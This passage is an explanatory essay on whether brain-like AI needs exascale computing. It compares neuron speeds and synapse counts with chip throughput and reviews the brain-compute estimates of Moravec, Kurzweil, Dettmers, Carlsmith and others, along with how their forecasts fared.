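# Does the human brain's processing speed matter for building brain-like AI, and does it take exascale computing?

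## Neuron speed, brain capacity and computer speed: what is being compared

Brain-like AI loosely means computer systems that copy the workings of the human brain, or that do what people do with their brains by other means. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, lists estimates of the computing this takes, going back to a 1958 book in which the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the brain's nerve cells, or neurons, together handle about 10^11 bits a second. Later estimates are many orders of magnitude higher. A single neuron is very slow compared with a computer chip, but the brain has so many connections between neurons that researchers often put their combined rate near or above 10^18 operations a second, the level that defines an exascale computer. Whether a machine has to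 reach that rate depends on what counts as an operation.

### How a neuron signals

A neuron receives signals through its dendrites, which branch off from the cell body, and sends signals along a single long fibre, the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and charged atoms flow in, causing a brief jump in voltage called a spike.

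The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, which meet other neurons at synapses. At each synapse it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals into the narrow gap between the two cells. The chemicals open channels in the receiving neuron, which shifts its voltage up at an excitatory synapse and down at an inhibitory one. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this shift with one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. Much of what neuroscientists call learning consists of changes to these weights. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event, and it is the usual unit for counting the brain's operations.

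Neurotransmitter release is partly random, and at some release sites fewer than one spike in ten triggers it. Neurons also exchange slower chemical signals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and some pass current directly to their neighbours. Carlsmith treats these mechanisms as probably needing little computation to model, but not all of the experts he consulted agreed.

### How many neurons, and how fast

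The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, at 95% confidence. A later study used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and points to between 61 and 73 billion, with no clear explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure and stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. The disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with computers, since the whole disputed range spans less than a factor of two. Which part of the brain a claim covers matters more. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, so a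 simulation of "the cortex" leaves out roughly four neurons in five.

Synapse counts are much less certain. Most estimates Carlsmith found give each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15.

Average firing rates are uncertain too. Recordings in living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, but electrodes tend to pick up the busier cells. The average can also be estimated from the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith relies on Peter Lennie, who calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second and that 1.8 a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure, describing cortical neurons as sending up to around ten spikes a second.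 The energy argument looks like the better guide to the average because it does not depend on which cells an electrode reaches, though any error in the energy assumed per spike would make the estimate wrong as well.

Neurons can fire much faster than their average rate. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, took slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients and drove 92 fast-spiking cells with increasingly strong current until their spikes began to fail. The cells reached an average of 338 spikes a second over half a second, or 453 a second based on the shortest gap between two spikes. But these are specialised inhibitory cells pushed to their limit. Several older estimates of the brain's capacity assumed 100 spikes a second for all neurons, and if Carlsmith's range is right, that assumption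 alone makes them 100 to 1,000 times too high.

Boudkkazi and Debanne (2024), in *Enhanced Release Probability without Changes in Synaptic Delay during Analogue–Digital Facilitation*, split the time a signal takes to get from one neuron to the next into travel along the axon and the delay at the synapse. The synaptic delay is 150 to 500 microseconds in mammals at body temperature, according to *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling*. In that study's own recordings, the average time from a spike in one neuron to a spike in the next was 1.4 milliseconds. In slices of rat cortex, Boudkkazi and Debanne treated a stable lag of about 1 to 5 milliseconds as the sign of a direct connection.

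Distance adds a good deal more delay. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, applied small electrical pulses to the brain's surface in 74 epilepsy patients and timed the response at other electrodes. In adults, the signals moved at about 3 to 6 metres a second along long-range fibres and reached 2 to 3 along short ones, with typical delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds for both. Speed varies widely between individual axons, because thick axons with a fatty insulating sheath conduct much faster than thin bare ones. The mouse study *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* cites about 0.2 metres a second for thin uninsulated axons in the cortex, while *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that the thickest human axons may reach 30. Romero-Santiago,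 Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, a preprint based on 17 people, found mostly slow connections and a few very fast ones.

### Latency and throughput

A clock times the steps of a computer chip. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that Carlsmith uses as a reference point, ticks about 1.5 billion times a second, so about two million ticks pass in the 1.4 milliseconds between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's. That ratio is correct but easy to misread, because a tick is only the interval at which circuits move to their next step, whereas a single spike can act on thousands of synapses, and neurons have no common clock.

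The ratio measures latency, the time that one step or one response takes. Throughput is the total work done each second by all the parts together. Suppose one fast unit takes a microsecond per operation, while 100 million slow units each take 10 milliseconds. The fast unit performs a million operations a second, and the slow units together perform 10 billion, which is 10,000 times the throughput. The fast unit needs a second to complete a million operations that do not depend on each other, while the slow units need only 10 milliseconds. But if 1,000 operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before, the fast unit finishes in a millisecond and the slow units take 10 seconds. Adding more slow units does not shorten that time.

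So slow parts rule out long chains of steps in a short time, but they do not rule out a very large total. Modern chips exploit the same fact. At one operation per tick the V100 would manage 1.5 billion a second, but by Nvidia's specifications it can perform about 82,000 at every tick, which brings it to some 125 trillion. (The estimate of 10 bits a second for the flow of information in the human brain, which The New York Times (2024) reported, is not a count of operations at all.)

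### FLOP/s, exascale and precision

The usual measure of a computer's throughput is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Exascale means at least 10^18 FLOP/s, by convention at 64-bit precision. The first confirmed exascale machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in May 2022. It reached about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the ranking's standard test, solving a very large system of linear equations.

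The 64-bit convention matters because arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data, so a chip can do far more of it each second. Shorter numbers are also less precise. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Makers of AI chips quote their speeds for short numbers. The V100's 125 trillion FLOP/s is for multiplying 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's 64-bit figure is 7.8 trillion, a sixteenth as much.

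Carlsmith plots the V100 chip, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, alongside the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17. By those figures, 4,000 V100s would match Fugaku, but at 64-bit precision it would take about 50,000. Supercomputers are rated on 64-bit operations, so a cluster of AI chips with an advertised total of 10^18 low-precision operations a second is not an exascale computer in the supercomputing sense.

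Matching the brain may not require 64-bit arithmetic. Carlsmith collected estimates that a synapse's strength holds a few bits of information (at least 4.7 in one study) and that a neuron's voltage has a resolution of six or seven bits. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. If so, a machine could match the brain's rate of operations while falling well short of exascale on the official test.

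FLOP/s also measures only one aspect of a computer's performance. The arithmetic units sit idle if memory is too small or if memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can fetch stored data, is too low. Carlsmith's estimates assume that neither is a constraint, but he notes that in AI and brain modelling, memory or bandwidth is often the limit rather than FLOP/s.

### The counting formula

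Most estimates of the brain's capacity are versions of one multiplication:

**FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event**

The first two terms, the number of synapses and their average rate, together give the number of synaptic events each second. Golosio and colleagues roughly estimate that the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface can produce a billion such events a second. Both terms have true values that can be measured, however roughly, and better instruments would narrow the ranges.

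The last term, FLOP per synaptic event, is different because no instrument can measure it. A synapse does not perform floating-point arithmetic, so the number depends on how much of the synapse's behaviour a modeller chooses to include. If a spike only needs to move the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, one addition is enough. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith reviews, allowed 40 FLOP to follow the rise and decay of the synapse's effect over some 20 milliseconds. Ray Kurzweil in 2005 allowed about 1,000 calculations per event, to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites. This thousandfold range comes from different modelling choices rather than conflicting measurements.

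Multiplying by the firing rate assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With an interval of one millisecond, each synapse is updated 1,000 times a second rather than 0.1 to 1 times, which raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The formula also covers only the passing of signals across synapses. Carlsmith accounts separately for the processes that determine whether a neuron fires, for learning, and for other kinds of signalling.

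### Copying the brain and matching it

An estimate of this kind can answer two different questions. One is about simulation, which means reproducing the brain's parts and their activity, and the other is about a functional match, which means performing the brain's tasks as well as it does, by any mechanism.

Simulating a brain is different from matching its abilities, and a computer can do either without the other. Golosio and colleagues simulate 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, with about 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. They check the result by comparing its spike statistics with those from an earlier version of their software. That is the right test for their purpose, but the model represents a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest, and they don't test whether it can recognise anything. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is better than any person at long division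 but contains nothing like a neuron.

A complete map of an animal's neurons and their connections does not guarantee that a simulation will reproduce its behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Carlsmith is interested in matching what the brain can do, and he uses its mechanisms as evidence of the computing power required. He notes that a sound count of the brain's operations would give a rate sufficient for its tasks, given the right software, but that a cleverer design might need much less. Showing that the count is also a minimum would take a further argument.

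Running an AI system also has different computing requirements from training it. Inference compute is the number of operations needed to run a trained system, and training compute is the total used to produce it, mostly by running it on many examples and adjusting its stored numbers. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The counting formula gives a rate, in FLOP/s, so it helps show whether a machine could run a brain-like system in real time. Training compute is a total, in FLOP. A machine half as fast can do the same training in twice the time, but running a system in real time requires a minimum speed.

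There are three main views on what brain-like AI requires. The first is that hardware must first match the brain's processing rate, which supporters of this view often put at 10^18 FLOP/s or more. The second is that far less than exascale is enough. Carlsmith, for example, thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough. The third is that the real requirements are sensing, language and learning, which faster hardware alone will not supply.

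## The view that hardware must first match the brain

On the hardware-first view, nobody will build a machine with human abilities until computers are about as powerful as the brain, and once they are, the software will follow fairly soon. Its best-known defenders are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Both used the brain's processing rate to predict when intelligent machines would arrive, but neither thought matching human abilities would take an exascale computer. Moravec estimated that it would take 10^14 instructions a second, and Kurzweil about 10^16 calculations a second. The exascale figures come mostly from people who wanted to simulate the brain's neurons rather than match its abilities.

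### Moravec's retina estimate

Moravec wanted a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing power. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood what it does and engineers had already written programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the optic nerve. It has about a million fibres, and each one signals whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes the whole image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work comes to:

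1 million patches × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, since it may only move data or compare two numbers, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

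The weakest step is the scaling, which assumes that a given volume of brain does about as much useful work as the same volume of retina. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Moravec admitted that most of the brain remains mysterious, but thought its neurons all seemed to work about as hard as those in the visual system. The result also depends on what he scaled by, and that choice can change it a hundredfold. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 counts of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain would give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12.

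Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have made the match equally consistent with a brain ten times more or less powerful.

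Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second is for matching the brain's function with efficient programs that do the job of whole groups of neurons, as an edge detector does. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he said was probably too few to simulate one. In the Edge essay he wrote that representing every neuron would take more computing power, "maybe a lot", and would rule out more efficient solutions. The advantage was that a programmer with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram could simply run the network, without having to invent those solutions.

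### Why software would follow

When Moravec entered the field in the early 1970s, most AI researchers thought their computers were already fast enough. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed the field lacked theory and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained the slow progress differently. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding was tight and the number of research groups grew, so researchers went from sharing million-dollar machines to owning $10,000 workstations of about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across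 the country.

He also described how faster computers made programs more capable. At 1 MIPS a vision program could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed features when computers ran at 10 MIPS. Above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs of 1998 learned everything that way. On this account, faster hardware reduces the programmer's work, because a program can learn from data what people would otherwise have to work out and write down.

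The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published together with Moravec's replies. Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the computing power each researcher has, most researchers shouldn't be fired and the rest given supercomputers. He also objected to the choice of examples, arguing that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they knew computing power was the limit there. These researchers worked instead on problems limited by how much a program knew, which faster computers might not help solve.

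Moravec replied that AI researchers could never afford supercomputers, and that giving the equipment of 99% of laboratories to the other 1% would have put that 1% only about seven years ahead. On the second objection, he argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Here he concedes much of Hanson's point, since a faster chip does not supply knowledge. His argument about learning is better, though learning also requires suitable examples and a method that works.

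### Kurzweil's estimate and his date

In 2005 Kurzweil collected estimates for separate brain regions and scaled each one up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate for the retina gave 10^14 calculations a second. Software that locates sounds as well as people do needed about 10^11, and Kurzweil assumed that the brain regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so this also gave about 10^14. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, needed 10^8, which gave 10^15 for the whole brain. He then adopted 10^16 to be safe. He thought the agreement between these results supported the method, but two of the three scale up from early sensory processing, where the brain's job is easiest to describe.

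The other way was the counting formula, which Kurzweil used in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The 200 matches the five milliseconds he allowed for a neuron to reset after firing, so it is closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to its average. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same formula gives 10^13 to 10^14.

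In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020, and that programmers would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. He called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and said the software mattered more.

He expected the software within a decade because he thought it would come largely from studying the brain, and that such research would speed up as computers did. Brain scanning relies on heavy computation, so faster computers would produce sharper scans, from which engineers could copy the brain's methods. He compared this to the Human Genome Project, which would have taken thousands of years at the sequencing speed available when it was proposed, but finished on time in 2003 because sequencing speed doubled every year. The comparison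 is incomplete because the genome project only had to read a sequence, whereas a map of the brain would not be enough to explain how the brain works. The map of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s nervous system did not explain how that system works either.

Kurzweil did not think his date depended on estimating the brain's processing rate correctly. He calculated that if his figure was a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years, and that even a billionfold error would mean a delay of about 21. By that calculation, an exascale requirement would have moved his forecast by a few years at most. The argument only works if computing power keeps doubling about every ten months, the rate needed for a thousandfold gain in eight years.

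### Where exascale comes from

The higher figures appear once the aim changes from matching the brain's abilities to reproducing its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, looked at what it would take to copy an individual brain into software. They could not say how much biological detail such a copy would need, so they gave separate requirements for different levels. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces three of them, with the years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected the computing power to be available:

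| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer | $1 million of ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The first level reproduces neurons, their connections and their spikes. Electrophysiology adds the voltages and currents in different parts of each cell, and the metabolome adds the concentrations of the chemicals inside. The roadmap's full list runs from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model that groups neurons into populations, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules. Exascale is one entry in this list, and it is the right target if spikes and connections are the details that matter, which the roadmap does not prove.

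Kurzweil also gave a higher figure, 10^19 calculations per second, for copying a particular person. This is based on 10^16 synaptic events per second, with 1,000 calculations for each event.

*The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, a 2009 paper from IBM's cortical simulation group, led by Dharmendra Modha, estimated that simulating the whole human cortex in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s and about four petabytes of memory. The group had simulated a network about 4.5% of that size on a machine with a peak speed of roughly 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and it ran about 83 times slower than real time. Dividing the machine's speed by 0.045 and multiplying by 83 gives about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the paper's estimate. So the estimate is a requirement for running this group's software on this kind of computer, and it includes any time the processors spent waiting for data. Press coverage from about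 the same time, citing Modha, put the requirement for simulating a human brain at 36.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 27 times lower.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram made exascale computing part of his case for the Human Brain Project, a large research programme the European Union chose to fund in 2013. He wanted to model the human brain cell by cell, and expected computers powerful enough to do it by about 2020. The project ended in 2023 without producing such a model.

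The counting formula reaches the same level with high inputs:

10^15 synapses × 10 spikes a second × 100 FLOP per synaptic event = 10^18 FLOP/s

None of these inputs is absurd, but the first is at the top of the usual range, and the second, the spike rate, is at least ten times Carlsmith's average. Using one spike a second instead lowers the total to 10^17. The 100 FLOP figure is a modelling choice. The formula therefore gives an exascale result when each uncertain number is set high, and Carlsmith's best guess is far lower.

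There is still a good argument for aiming for exascale computing, since nobody knows which details of the brain can safely be left out. Copying too many wastes computing power, but copying too few may produce a machine that doesn't work. If computing is cheap and understanding is scarce, it makes sense to include the extra detail. This is a reason to treat exascale as a safe amount of computing power for a simulation, but it doesn't show that a less powerful machine would fail.

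### Computation inside the neuron

Some estimates go well past exascale because they assume a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that Kurzweil's formula left out most of what neurons do. He relied especially on dendritic spikes, which are jumps in voltage that start in a branch of the dendrites. These spikes can strengthen signals in neighbouring branches whether or not the cell fires. He thought that, with them included, a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, an AI system that looks for patterns by applying the same filters to every part of an image.

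Dettmers then estimated the size of the filters. About 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, and he gave each a filter of 3 branches × 4 dendrites × 5 time steps, or 60 numbers. The cerebellum also has about 100 million Purkinje cells, which are far larger and receive around 100,000 connections each. He gave each of them a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000 numbers. He based the five time steps on psychological findings that people take some 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is about two to six frames of video. His total was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a thousand times exascale. He called it a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation and much else.

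Dettmers's own post shows how much his estimate depends on his method. He writes that simulators usually model the flow of charge in neurons with an approximation that needs little computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution, which needs much more, because researchers know how to train a convolutional network and could not train the other kind of model. That may be a good engineering reason, but it doesn't show that the brain performs 10^21 operations a second. He also assigns almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. This is hard to reconcile with the few people born without a cerebellum who still learned to walk and talk, though late and with difficulty.

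Dettmers argues that because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, evolution should have removed any waste. He thinks it naive to expect engineers to do the same job with far less computation when they don't even know how the brain learns. This is probably the best argument for treating the brain's processing rate as a minimum. But evolution had to work with living cells, which grow, repair themselves and signal by moving charged atoms. Even if the brain's design is close to the best possible for cells, we can infer little from it about the minimum a chip would need. Dettmers himself raises the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly well without copying the details of a bird. He sees some truth in it, but thinks the hard part is deciding which details to drop.

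*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) strengthened the case for viewing a neuron as a network. The researchers fed random patterns of input to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model well. When the researchers removed the model's NMDA receptors, which make dendrites respond out of proportion to their input, a single hidden layer was enough.

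The experiment measured how complex the relation between a neuron's inputs and output is, and traced much of that complexity to the dendrites, which counts against treating a neuron as a simple adder. The result also seems to support a very high estimate of the brain's total computation. Networks of the size used in the experiment perform millions of operations for every millisecond of one neuron's activity, so 86 billion neurons would require around 10^20 FLOP/s or more.

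That total is the computation needed for an imitation, though, and imitating a device can take far more computation than the device itself does. Simulating the electrical behaviour of a computer chip takes a huge number of operations to reproduce a single addition, because the simulation has to follow every voltage along the way. Similarly, the artificial network had to reproduce whatever the modelled neuron did in response to random input, whether or not a brain would use it. The researchers also required a match to the millisecond, but other neurons may not need that much precision, since transmission at synapses is partly random. Training does not necessarily find the network that does the job with the least computation, either. On the other hand, the total could be too low, because the experiment did not cover learning and the neuron was a rat's. The experiment shows that a neuron can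 do something complicated, but not how much of that complexity the brain needs.

### A 2025 estimate above exascale

In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, a preprint from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate the brain's maximum processing speed at 1.72 × 10^18 or 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, depending on the method. Their evidence comes from simulating only small groups of model neurons, called "neural spheres", which are arranged in a ball to save energy. They simulated groups of ten neurons with different patterns of connection, and one group of five from 221,551 starting conditions. Some groups settled into long repeating patterns of spikes, and others fired irregularly. Ma and Guo suggest that the brain stores memories in the repeating patterns, processes information with the irregular ones, and combines many such groups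 into larger structures.

To express the brain's speed in FLOP/s, Ma and Guo treated either the output of a single spike, or the amount of memory that the brain can operate on in a given time, as equal to several floating-point operations. Their results depend mostly on these equivalences, but they concede that their proposed architecture is not well suited to floating-point arithmetic and that the brain needs a different measure. The memory-based method also depends on their storage estimates, which range nearly a thousandfold, from 8 × 10^15 to 7 × 10^18 bytes.

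Even the lower figure, 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, comes to 20 million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Neurons have up to 10,000 synapses each and fire no more than once a second on average, so this is at least 2,000 FLOP per synaptic event, twice what even Kurzweil allowed. The simulated groups fired much faster than neurons do on average. Two averaged 76 and 167 spikes a second, and a third reached about 340, roughly the rate at which the fast-spiking human cells studied by Wang and colleagues began to fail.

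Ma and Guo checked their result against Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. For their highest estimate of the brain's rate, 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, they calculated a minimum of 2.37 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so they concluded that it is 79% efficient and that their estimate is reasonable. However, at body temperature, that many operations would need 2.37 watts if each one erased 128 bits, the size of two 64-bit numbers, so the calculation works out as if the brain did arithmetic at a supercomputer's precision. With the 8-bit operations that Carlsmith thinks would be enough, the minimum falls to about 0.3 watts and the efficiency to 10%. Any smaller estimate of the brain's rate would pass the same test, so the check shows only that the laws of physics allow the brain to reach this rate.

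### How the dated forecasts fared

The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time. In 1998 he expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005. He also predicted that home computers would have the same power before 2030. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. The card alone cost about twice the $1,000 he expected for the whole computer, but his deadline is still several years away.

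Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was accurate, but his forecast for prices was far too optimistic. He expected a machine with 10^16 calculations a second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by 2020. That year Nvidia released the RTX 3080 at $699, with about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, which is nearly 500 times less for the same money. Counting operations at lower precision narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Sandberg and Bostrom came closer in their roadmap, which they published with a date of 2019 for an exascale supercomputer. Frontier entered the rankings in 2022.

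Dettmers expected a much longer wait. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 had achieved 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a test that depends heavily on moving data, and he calculated that computers would need 21 doublings from there to reach 10^21. He estimated that this would happen between 2037 and 2078, depending on the pace of doubling, and thought 2078 was the most realistic date. The record on the same test rose to about 16 × 10^15 by 2020 and only slightly further by 2025, so at that rate his target is still decades away. AI has improved far faster than this test score since he wrote, which suggests that the score was a poor guide to when machines would gain human abilities.

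The software forecasts did less well than the hardware ones. If Moravec's figure was right, supercomputers have had the power of a human brain since 2005, and single chips since Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017. No machine with human abilities appeared at either date. Moravec could fairly answer that the supercomputers of 2005 were busy with other work, and that he had always tied progress to what ordinary AI researchers could afford. But many of those researchers could afford a V100 in 2017, so his answer doesn't explain that date. Kurzweil's date for the software, 2029, has not yet come. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he also predicted that by that year a machine would be able to pass a Turing test, which means passing for a human in conversation.

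A weaker version of the hardware-first view has held up better. Dettmers, who rejected Kurzweil's numbers, agreed that good ideas from the 1990s had been impractical on the computers of the time, and that progress was rapid once researchers could run them on graphics chips. Moravec had expected AI developers to need far more computing power than their users. In 1998 he described supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, that would learn from large sets of examples at the factory. The makers would then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. His figure of 10^14 was for running one of those cheaper machines and did not include the computation needed for learning.

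## The case that exascale computing is not needed

Most estimates that reach 10^18 FLOP/s describe the computation needed to reproduce the brain's parts. A machine that only has to do what the brain does may need far less. This argument usually starts from a 2020 report by Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computation required. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, changed some of the inputs behind Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and arrived at about 10^14, roughly the speed of one gaming graphics card.

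### The question Carlsmith asked

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. His examples include writing code within an hour to solve a complex problem described in English, and reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* within a week. Only the inputs and outputs count, so a machine could meet the standard without being conscious or resembling a brain internally.

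In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the full report, Carlsmith (2020) compares estimating the computing power that would match the brain with planning a brick bridge across a river that has only one bridge so far. If the existing bridge is brick, counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not the minimum needed. If it is steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to. For the same reason, Carlsmith doesn't claim that the brain is equivalent to any particular number of FLOP/s.

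### Counting the signals between cells

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Brain cells contain a huge amount of chemistry. But a process inside a cell can only affect performance by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out or summarise the rest. This gives a sum of three costs:

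**FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling**

Standard neuron signalling covers the effects of spikes at synapses and the process that makes a neuron fire. Carlsmith applies the counting formula to the synapses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses produce 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, a range that includes a single addition and Sarpeshkar's figure of 40 and leaves room for complications. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the synapses.

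Modelling when neurons fire might seem cheap by comparison, because the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. But a synapse only needs computation when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less, whereas a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The cost then depends on the model:

- The units in many artificial neural networks add up their inputs and set any negative total to zero. Performing that last step every 10 milliseconds for 10^11 neurons takes about 10^13 FLOP/s.
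- Eugene Izhikevich's simplified neuron model reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells for 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and treats the compute it requires as the upper end, so the range for firing is again 10^13 to 10^17.

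Some of the evidence for simple models comes from the retina, where researchers can control the input and record the output. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister reported that a simple model's predictions of how retinal cells would respond to a film correlated 80% with their real responses. The cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated only 85 to 90% with each other, so a better model could explain little more. A group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters also supports simple models, since networks with very different synapse strengths can produce nearly the same rhythm. It is unclear how far such results extend to the rest of the brain. Many tests of neuron models use slices of tissue and inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites.

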